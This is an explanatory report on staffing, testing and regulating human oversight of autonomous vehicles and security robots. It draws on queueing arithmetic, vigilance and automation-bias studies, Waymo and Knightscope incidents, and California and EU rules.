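If requests triple to 300 an hour and operators can answer 150, the queue grows by 150 an hour. After one hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour. If requests then fall back to 100 an hour, operators can reduce the backlog by only 50 an hour and need three more hours to clear it.

This calculation assumes that a waiting robot can send more requests. If each robot instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue settles at a lower level. Fifty moving robots send 150 requests an hour, which is exactly what the operators can handle. Of the 50 robots standing still, five are getting an answer and 45 are waiting, each for about 18 minutes. Half the fleet is then blocking something at any moment, although no robot has a fault.

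Nobody outside Waymo can run the same calculation for its fleet, because the number of requests per hour is not public. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but these figures do not describe the night of the blackout. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven autonomous-vehicle companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

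### Why requests arrive together

If the 100 robots sent requests independently, the hourly total would average 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so an hour with 300 requests would practically never happen by chance. That happens when one event affects many robots at once, such as a storm that floods every ramp, a fire alarm that sends everyone into the garages, or a software update that makes every robot mistake the new floor markings for an obstacle. A fleet is especially prone to these surges because all its robots run the same software and tend to hesitate at the same things, while a hundred human drivers would not all be unsure about the same dark light.

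An event that causes a surge in requests for help can also affect the people who should answer them. The San Francisco blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Waymo's buildings lost power before the requests surged. A security company would have the same problem if its control room were in the same district as the garages it watches.

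Finally, one stopped robot can leave others needing help. A post from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, describes robotaxis blocking one another during the blackout and notes that someone may have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

It is better for an owner to base staffing on the single event that could make the most robots call at once than on an average month, which is the only situation in which the calculation is easy.

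### Whether a person would notice

Even a quick answer to a clear question can be wrong, a possibility the queue example left out. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

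Markey's office asks whether the agent had a U.S. driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause of the mistake. Only agents working abroad are exempt from needing a U.S. licence, and the usual delay to Waymo's American centres is about 0.15 seconds, though the connection could have been worse that morning. The agent may have looked too briefly, or assumed from the passing cars that the bus was not loading. The investigation is still open.

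Psychologists have studied how people miss things on screens since the Second World War, when radar operators seemed to overlook submarines towards the end of their shifts. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face one small step a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

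Experienced staff with more varied work may maintain their performance better. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that professional screeners' detection stayed about the same over an hour of simulated screening.

Rare targets seem to be a harder problem to solve than long shifts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in pictures of overlapping objects, resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

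Experts show the same effect at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

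About one in a hundred alerts from the garage detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate is true, which is close to the condition in the tool experiment where tools were rarest. The detector alone catches 95% of emergencies, but if the operator also missed 30% of true alerts, the whole system would catch 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. The 30% is only a rough guide, because a man lying on an empty floor is easier to see than a tool in a crowded bag.

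Staff can also miss unlisted events because they aren't looking for them. People who concentrate on one task can fail to see something obvious but unexpected, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

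In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (2014), Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer gave a CCTV monitoring task to 84 infantry personnel with experience of such work and 87 civilians. An unexpected, clearly visible event took place in the part of the scene they were watching, and 66% failed to notice it. The share was 55% when the event was relevant to the task and 79% when it was not. Experience made no difference. So an operator's instructions affect what the operator notices, and operators told to watch for intruders may well overlook a leaking pipe.

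### Following the machine

People also tend to accept an automated system's output, even when they can check it. This *automation bias* leads to omission errors, where the person does nothing because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where the person follows a wrong recommendation.

For *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students carry out simple simulated flight tasks. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it in about 65% of cases.

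In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
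| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Some of the gap may come from the cases, since people are most tempted to accept a wrong suggestion when the case is ambiguous.

Omission errors are more worrying than commission errors for a patrol system. An unlisted event often produces no alert, and an operator who has come to believe that alerts cover everything important has little reason to open the live video. A human check should prevent commission errors, though the first check at Kenwood High School did not. The Austin case fits neither kind, because the car had stopped correctly and the person's answer set it moving again.

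### One person and several robots

A simple limit on how many robots one person can manage is the time between a robot's requests divided by the time each request takes. Olsen and Wood (2004) develop this idea in *Fan-out*. If each robot makes one request an hour and each request takes 2 minutes, the limit is 60/2 = 30 robots. This calculation leaves out queues and the effort of switching between robots. An operator who switches from a garage in one city to a warehouse in another first has to work out what the picture shows.

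Experiments find that one person can handle fewer robots when they have to do more than answer questions. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. The participants set the robots' routes and steered their cameras. Performance rose between 4 and 8 robots and fell between 8 and 12, while workload kept rising.

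Adams, Hamell and Walker found a much higher limit in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, a more recent study of U.S. military field exercises in which one commander directed more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions went ahead. The commander gave groups of robots orders such as surveying a building and left the details to them. The exercises also had a team around the commander and a plan that everyone knew, which few security desks have overnight.

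Good alerts reduce the load too, as they did even for the people who supervised a single Spot robot for Jiang and colleagues.

### What people do better

People are still useful as security operators despite these findings. The experiments mostly tested watching, which people do badly, and an operator's other tasks suit them better.

People can find out what a camera does not show, for example by phoning a tenant to ask whether the man trying car doors is her husband. They can also connect an observation with events elsewhere. Each Waymo car could detect that a traffic light was dark, but anyone following the news that afternoon knew that a third of the city had no power and that the next several hundred lights would be dark too. People can also reach agreements with others, such as deciding with a fire officer which vehicle should move first.

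Operators are therefore best used to decide cases that the system has already picked out, with the picture, the context and a phone at hand. The wording of the question also matters, because a yes-or-no question like the one about the school bus gives a tired agent only one chance to get it right. Asking "What should the car do, and why?" takes longer but makes the agent look at the scene. An easier safeguard is to ask a second person whenever an answer would make the machine less cautious about something it has identified as dangerous.

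### Remedies for an overloaded desk

Each measure below can be tested on the hypothetical queue of 300 requests an hour. The arithmetic is more reliable than the evidence from practice, which is mostly missing.

*Priority rules* put urgent requests first. Suppose that 30 of the 300 requests are urgent. With all five operators busy, an urgent request waits on average 1/(150 − 30) hours, or 30 seconds. Operators then have time for only 120 of the other 270, so after an hour a new routine request faces a wait of 150/120 hours, or 75 minutes. This is a very good trade if the software can tell which requests are urgent. But it may label unlisted events in particular as routine, so a request that has waited for some time should move up the queue whatever its label. Waymo has a system that ranks problems by priority, but it has not published results.

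*Surge staff* can restore normal waits if they start early enough. Twelve operators would bring the mean wait at 300 requests an hour back to about 27 seconds. If the seven extra people start after half an hour, 75 requests will be waiting, and twelve operators can shorten the queue by only 60 an hour, so clearing it takes another 75 minutes. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. People on call at home would need to log in within minutes, from places that still have power, and they need regular practice at the job. Waymo says it has more than 100 specialists available around the clock for major incidents. If this arrangement existed in December, it evidently did not prevent the backlog.

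*Group decisions* answer all requests with the same cause at once. Suppose two thirds of the 300 requests are about dark lights, and after half an hour a supervisor tells all the robots how to treat such lights. This removes 50 of the 75 requests in the queue and cuts new requests to 100 an hour, so the operators can clear the remaining 25 in half an hour without extra staff. This is the most effective of the measures for a shared cause, and Waymo chose it. However, a wrong decision now affects the whole fleet. In the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where a car that treated the dark light as a four-way stop might have ignored an officer's signal. The supervisor should set an end time for the instruction, and a few robots should keep sending requests so that someone notices when the instruction is wrong for the situation.

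*Inserted test alerts* counter the tendency to miss rare events. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. A garage with one emergency every ten nights could add one test alert a night, so that the operator sees eleven real or simulated emergencies in that time. These would still make up only about one alert in ten, and the tests take up time that a real caller might need. The software should hold tests back when the queue is long and prevent anyone from forwarding one to the police.

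*Limits on alerts per operator* keep some capacity free. In the invented queue, each operator normally gets 20 requests an hour and is busy two thirds of the time. At 28 an hour, still below the maximum of 30, the mean wait rises from 24 seconds to about five minutes. The research does not establish one limit that suits every desk, because the right limit depends on how long requests take and how much harm waiting does. The owner also has to decide where the excess alerts go, since a limit alone only moves the queue elsewhere. Sending them to a second desk is better than dropping those with the lowest scores, because a strange but dangerous scene may well score low.

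### Rules for human oversight

Under rules California adopted in 2026, driverless vehicle companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order vehicles out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A company can miss the 30-second limit even if its average wait is shorter. In the invented queue on a normal night, the mean wait is 24 seconds, but about 22% of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds. Having seven operators instead of five would reduce this to about 2%.

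Another state law, SB 1246, will penalise robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). It takes effect in July 2028. According to Senator Dave Cortese's office, the law aims to give first responders a direct line to someone who can act (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

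A California Legislature analysis describes an early version of the state's bill that required one remote assistant or driver for every three vehicles. For 3,000 cars, that would mean 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles ask for help. This objection has merit, since the wait for help depends on the number of requests per hour and how many minutes each one takes. But regulators cannot base a rule on those numbers while companies keep them secret. A later version, which CalMatters summarises, required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That comes closer to addressing the problem, though the capacity is useful only if enough people are available to answer.

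The European Union regulates oversight more generally in its AI Act, with most duties limited to systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 14 is addressed to the companies that make them. They must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
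- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt. Separate confirmation matters because a second check adds less if the person making it can see the first person's answer.

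Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the systems work. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use of the system and inform the maker and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months and tell employees before using such a system at work. Neither article sets a maximum wait or a maximum number of alerts per operator, but a company that gave one untrained person 300 alerts an hour would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

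Many security systems fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes remote face recognition, emotion recognition, systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and systems that set priorities for sending police, fire crews or ambulances. It also covers several police uses. The law separately bans live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. A camera program that looks for smoke, guns or people lying down, without identifying anyone, is probably not high-risk unless it serves one of the listed purposes. The invented garage robot would probably not be high-risk either, but the K5's face matching would be.

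The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

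## Testing with unlisted events and judging a deployment

An owner can staff the desk well and meet every legal duty without knowing whether the system would notice an emergency. The owner can't tell from a long quiet period either, as a trial in Dublin, Ohio, shows.

### Dublin, 2025 to 2026

On 25 July 2025, police in Dublin, Ohio, put a K5, the model that Huntington Park leases, on patrol in the Rock Cress Parking Garage and called it DubBot. The city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026 because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs" (Vugrincic, 2026, *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*). It had identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests. Landymore, in *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests*, adds that it never spotted anything that needed a police response.

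If the robot reported no incidents in the garage, either none occurred or it missed them all. The table gives the chance that a robot reports nothing, depending on how many incidents occur and what share of them it misses.

| Incidents | Robot misses 50% | Robot misses 80% | Robot misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 100% |

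If four incidents occurred, a robot that misses half of them would report none about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Zero reports would then be fairly good evidence that the robot was worse than that, but they would be no evidence if nothing had occurred. Dublin therefore needed a separate count of incidents, such as from emergency calls or a fixed camera. Knutsson reports in *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* that the city collected no other performance metrics. The reason given is that the pilot was a test before any expansion, but that seems more like a reason to collect them.

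Excélsior's *Despiden a robot de tránsito que patrulló 10 meses* claims that official records show nobody used the robot's emergency button. Vugrincic, Landymore and Knutsson do not mention this, and it is hard to reconcile with the lack of other metrics. Even if the claim is true, people may have left the button alone because they needed no help or because they didn't know what it was for.

The robot could also have missed incidents because it was off duty or on another level. Dexerto's *AI-powered "robo cops" are now patrolling Ohio* describes 12-hour shifts. If the robot worked one shift a day and the garage had four levels (an invented figure), it would be on duty and on the right level for one brief incident in eight. Even with perfect software, it would have a (7/8)⁴, or 59%, chance of reporting none of four such incidents.

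Or it may have deterred crime. The pilot could not show this, because the city also installed gate arms and mirrors in the garage after the pilot began, according to the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology*. Salem, Oregon, had a similar problem with its Daxbots. A police sergeant told 404 Media that complaints about the Salem garage were "drastically down" after the pilot ended, but it was unclear whether traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the patrols was the cause. Comparing each garage with a similar one that had no robot, over the same months, would have helped in both cities.

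The City of Dublin has recorded far more about its police licence plate readers than anyone recorded about the robot. It lists more than 130 documented investigative successes since summer 2024 and audits searches every month. Without a count of wrong or useless alerts, though, the successes don't show how well the readers work either.

Press reports disagree about how much Dublin paid. According to Vugrincic, Dublin paid $128,080 for two robots for one year and expected a refund of $60,532, which would make the net cost $67,548. Landymore writes that the whole $128,080 went on a single robot. Vugrincic's version is more likely, since the refund is nearly half the price and the second robot never entered service. Guessing Headlights' *$67,548 Dublin Police Robot Sacked From Service*, citing The Columbus Dispatch, reports that the second robot was meant to patrol Riverside Crossing Park, but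 the park lacked the infrastructure and Knightscope needed more time to build the robot. Dexerto's report that both robots were already patrolling therefore seems to be wrong. The "two-year pilot" in some reports was the original plan, at $238,440.

The 291 days from 25 July to 12 May come to about 3,500 hours at one 12-hour shift a day, which would put the robot's cost at about $19 an hour. 404 Media gives the average security guard's salary as about $40,000, which is also about $19 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. An employer pays more than the salary for a guard, but the robot's hourly figure excludes the city's staff time and assumes that the robot never missed a shift.

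### San Antonio and New York

San Antonio International Airport gave its K5 a narrower task, which made failures easier to notice. People set off door alarms in the secure area every day, and federal regulations require the airport to respond even though many are false, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* (2024). The robot was supposed to respond to the alarm and use its cameras to check the person's badge. An employee in the command centre would then decide whether the person was allowed there. The city council approved the lease in February 2024, at $21,000 for the first year. The airport's director, Jesus Saenz, said the airport could end the lease after as few as 30 days, according to the San Antonio Report.

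A spokesperson told 404 Media that in a one-month test the robot struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Star-Telegram's *Airport's robot failure, sheriff's car crash topped this week's news* also mentions unreliable video and audio. The airport returned the robot and refused to pay the $21,000, saying the project had never moved beyond a free testing period.

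404 Media dates the trial to 2024, but Landymore writes that the airport dropped the robot in May 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024) quotes a September 2024 announcement from Knightscope that the airport had received its K5, which fits the earlier date. The Star-Telegram summary appeared in May 2026, so Landymore may have mistaken the date of the news for the date of the decision.

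Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, defended the technology and suggested that customers had used the robots outside their recommended scope. But the company's announcement had named door alarms as part of the job, so Knightscope at least knew of that planned use.

A door alarm is a good test because the airport knows when the alarm began and where the robot should go. One alarm a day gives about 30 tests a month. The airport could have reported how often the robot reached the door, how long it took and how often the employee could read the badge. The press reports describe the failures without counting them, so it is unclear whether the robot failed 5 of 30 tests or 25.

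New York City's K5 robot began patrolling the Times Square subway station in September 2023. The police later said that it had "completed its pilot deployment", while the San Antonio Report describes the pilot as cut short. The robot had been in storage since early December, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, so it patrolled for about three months at most. It could not climb stairs, a major limitation in a subway station.

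KSAT, citing the New York station WABC, reports that officers accompanied the robot throughout its run. San Antonio also planned to send an employee along with its robot at first. Escorts are sensible for safety, but they change what the trial measures. If an officer frees the robot from a corner or answers a passenger's question before anyone presses the button, nobody learns what the robot would have done alone. Officers should at least record each time they step in.

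### The Proof News count

In a 2026 investigation published with 404 Media, the nonprofit newsroom Proof News counted at least 21 programmes since 2015, of which at least 13 (62%) had ended. Its reporters contacted the contract holders and searched news articles.

The method probably misses many deployments at private companies, which have little reason to announce them. SecurityInfoWatch reported that a Louisiana casino that received a K5 in 2024 was the tenth property under one agreement, which allowed for 43. It is unclear how Proof News counted these ten. If it left them all out, the share of programmes that have ended is 13 of 31 (42%) if all ten are still running, or 23 of 31 (74%) if all ten have ended. *The decline and fall of the security robot*, a post on the personal blog Off the Kuff, lists several sites in Houston that had K5s around 2021, including a hospital that was still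 using them about two years before the post.

A programme may also end for reasons other than failure. Salem's spokesperson, for example, said there was no more funding. Some contract holders did not answer, including the owners of the Stanford and Washington sites where K5s had accidents. The count shows that many customers stopped after trying a robot, which a buyer should know, but it doesn't show how often the robots missed an event, because no one measured that.

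### Who deserves the credit for a success

Success stories need the same care. The casino operator that kept ordering robots was presumably satisfied with them, but this may have been because of their visible presence. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told 404 Media that security robots are "a form of security theater, more optics than results".

A single good outcome can also mislead. Suppose a company credits its robot with stopping a theft from a car. A remote operator noticed a man at the car on the live video, switched on the robot's lights, shouted through its loudspeaker and phoned the police, and the man ran away. The robot provided a camera and a loudspeaker in the right place, but the operator understood what the man was doing and chose the response. If the operator had been busy with another site, the robot might have driven past the man.

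Robots' contributions may become harder to separate from people's. Knightscope bought a security guard company, Event Risk, in 2026, and its executives have told analysts that they want to combine its robots with human guards (Bosch, 2026, *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*). The combination may well work better than robots alone. To find out what the robot adds, a customer would have to run some shifts with guards only and compare them with shifts that use both.

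### Running a staged-event test

Real emergencies are too rare to test a system with. The hypothetical garage has one every ten nights, so collecting 60 would take 600 nights. With *staged events*, which somebody acts out or inserts on purpose, the owners can collect 60 in a month or two. The order of the steps matters because some are hard to do honestly after the results are in.

The owners first write down what counts as a success. For a person lying on the ground, success could mean that someone who can send help knows the person's level and bay within two minutes. Requiring only that the robot send an alert is too weak.

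Then they collect events from people who had no part in designing the system. The garage analysts' eight events were probably too easy. The night cleaner, a firefighter, an insurer who handles garage claims and guards from other sites could each describe the ten strangest things they have seen. Methods for finding gaps in a procedure can add more events. The owners should draw the test events from this pool at random, since people who choose by hand tend to pick events that are easy to act out.

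Half of the drawn events go to the design team, and someone outside the team keeps the other half secret. The team can keep improving the system on its own half, and the secret half then shows whether the improvements help with other events. If the robot handles 27 of the 30 known events but only 16 of the 30 secret ones, the second result is the better estimate of how it will handle an unlisted event. The secret events can serve as a test only once, because the team will then fix whatever failures they expose.

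The place and time of each test should also be random. Testers who choose for themselves tend to pick the ground floor at nine in the evening, when the light is good and the operator has just started the shift. Random selection will also produce tests in harder conditions, such as on the lowest level at 04:30 in the rain.

Some of the events should be odd but harmless, such as a man repairing his exhaust pipe, three people carrying a mattress, or a shop-window dummy in a passenger seat. Without them, a robot that calls the operator about everything would get a perfect score. False alarms on ordinary nights still need to be counted, because most come from wet floors and headlights, which nobody would think to stage.

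Finally, the testers time every step from the start of the event to a person's response. Inserted test alerts cover only the operator's part, while a staged event also tests the sensors, the rules and the connection. Suppose the testers stage 60 dangerous events in the garage, with these results:

| Stage | Events still in play | Lost here |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 60 | – |
| A sensor picked the event up | 54 | 6 |
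| The software recognised it | 40 | 14 |
| A rule led to an alert | 36 | 4 |
| A person responded correctly in time | 27 | 9 |

The system handled 45% of the events. With only 60 tests, the true share could plausibly be between about 33% and 58%. A manufacturer who counted alerts and staged every event in front of the camera could report 36 of 54, or 67%, for the same system. The results at each stage also help buyers and developers decide where to spend money. With perfect recognition, the system could handle up to 14 more events, though it would still fail on some of those for lack of a rule or an answer.

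Operators should know that tests happen but not when. Even so, sixty staged events in a month make emergencies much more common than usual. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the last row is probably too favourable. Spreading the tests over more nights reduces this effect.

Staging events to test a system can hurt people. After what happened at Kenwood High School, nobody should act out a gun attack in front of a live detection system while the police might respond. Testers can show the gun detector an imitation weapon in a closed building, with the police link disconnected and every dispatcher informed, and test the link separately with a harmless message. When testers stage other events, someone stands nearby to explain the scene to passers-by, and a code word stops the test if a real emergency occurs.

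### How many tests are enough

Even if the system handles every staged event, the number of tests limits how low a miss rate the owners can claim. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the owners can rule out any miss rate for which this chance is below 5%.

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of no misses in 60 tests is 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%, just under the limit. So after 60 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be almost 5%. To get that down to 1%, the owners need 300 tests without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the highest miss rate still possible.

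| Tests, all without a miss | Highest miss rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A system that misses a quarter of all events could therefore still pass all ten tests in an afternoon's demonstration. One miss in 60 tests raises the limit to 7.7%, and it then takes 93 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it back below 5%. Running 300 tests at two a night takes 150 nights, so the owner of a parking garage may reasonably settle for 60, though the owner of a chemical plant probably should not.

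The formula assumes that the tests are independent, so 60 different events give more evidence than 60 variations on one event, such as a man lying on the floor. If the 60 tests consist of 12 kinds of event, each repeated five times, and the robot handles all five repeats in much the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 12 tests, and the limit is then 22%.

A more serious limitation is that the result, like the guarantee of a prediction set, applies only to events similar to those in the pool. Even 300 successes do not prove a miss rate of 1% for events that no one anticipated.

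### What to log

A useful log lets someone reconstruct an event that the system did not recognise at the time. It can't consist of alerts alone. For the garage robot it would contain:

- where the robot was at every moment, and when it was charging or out of order
- the video and sensor readings, for long enough that a late complaint can still lead to them
- each detector's score, including scores below the threshold
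- the version of the software and of the procedure in use
- which rule fired, what the robot did and when
- when each alert went out, who opened it, what they decided and what they found out afterwards
- every time a person helped the robot, moved it or overruled it

All the clocks must agree, or nobody can tell whether a cancellation came before or after a phone call. Knutsson also wants cities to record how often people use the help button and whether the video helped to solve cases. Both are easy to record, and Dublin would have learned more from them than from a total of zero.

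The owners should keep a second record that doesn't depend on the robot, such as calls from tenants. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose the robot reports 6 incidents in a year, callers report 10, and 4 are in both records. The robot found 4 of the callers' 10, or 40%. If its 6 reports are also 40% of all incidents, there were 15. The two records together contain 12, so about three went unnoticed. This assumes the robot finds incidents at the same rate whether or not somebody calls. But a fight at a bright entrance is easier for both the robot and callers to notice than one in a dark corner, so the number missed is probably higher.

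Detailed logs also create a record of everyone who walks past. According to KSAT, Jalen McKee-Rodriguez, a San Antonio councilman who voted against the airport's robot, pointed out that a robot that can collect and transmit data could be used for surveillance whatever the airport intended. Some of Dublin's rules for its plate readers could also serve as safeguards here. Only trained staff have access, each search needs a documented reason, and software flags unusual activity, such as an officer searching far more than colleagues do. An owner can also delete ordinary video after a few weeks and keep only clips from an incident or a test.

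### Revising the procedure after an incident

After an incident, the easiest rule to write is one that would have prevented exactly that incident. Suppose a cyclist falls on the garage ramp at 02:00 and lies under his bicycle. The software labels the scene "parked bicycle", and the robot drives around him. The obvious new rule is to alert the operator when a bicycle lies on the ramp.

Before changing anything, the owners should save the log and find out which part of the system missed the event. Here the camera recorded it, but the software did not recognise it. The bicycle matters only because it hid most of the man, so the investigators list other ways a person could be hidden, such as by a blanket, a shopping trolley or a tipped-over wheelchair, or in a gap between two cars with only the legs showing. They might then write a broader rule that requires the robot to look from a second angle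 and check for body heat whenever it meets an object that was not there on its last round.

Next they test both rules on ten scenes with a hidden person and twenty harmless objects, none of which the programmers have seen. The figures are invented.

| | Hidden people found (of 10) | Alerts about harmless objects (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 2 | 1 |
| Bicycle rule | 3 | 1 |
| Second-look rule | 8 | 5 |

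The bicycle rule finds the cyclist but hardly anyone else. The second-look rule is much better, even allowing for the small number of tests, but it produces four more useless alerts. It also keeps the robot standing still for 20 minutes a night, at 30 seconds for each of 40 new objects, and somebody else may need the robot during that time.

A change can also break something that used to work, so the owners repeat the earlier tests, including those with harmless events. If the robot now stops on the ramp for its second look, it may block a car, a hazard the analysts had already listed. The owners should also check whether the new rule makes an old one unnecessary.

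Manufacturers may change the system too. Adam Pioth, who often visited the Daxbots at a campus in Tempe, Arizona, told 404 Media that they once shouted at him for trespassing. Later they would "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow". Nobody has explained the difference, but if a manufacturer does change a system, earlier test results may no longer apply. The owner should hear about every update in advance and repeat at least a sample of the tests.

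### What a buyer should ask to see

A buyer can ask for most of this before signing anything:

- results of staged tests at a similar site, with the failures, the number of tests and the name of whoever chose the events
- the complete alert log of an ordinary month at an existing customer's site, because a collection of the best clips says little about the other nights
- response times from the start of an event to a person's action, including the slowest ones
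- hours on patrol compared with hours promised
- how many people worked behind the robot, including chaperones and the manufacturer's remote staff, and what they did in each advertised success
- a list of customers who ended their contracts, with someone to phone at each
- a record of past failures and of what the manufacturer changed afterwards

A manufacturer may not have all of this evidence, and a small one may have almost none. The buyer can then treat the first months as a test and say so in the contract. The contract should name the task, for instance "reach the door within two minutes of an alarm and send a readable picture of the badge", to prevent later disputes about the recommended scope. It should also set the pass mark and the number of tests, let the buyer stage unannounced events, and allow the buyer to end the contract without paying if the robot fails.

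San Antonio had part of this. Its airport spent staff time on the failed test but says it paid no subscription fee. Dublin paid for the first year of two robots, one of which never patrolled, and was still expecting its refund in summer 2026.
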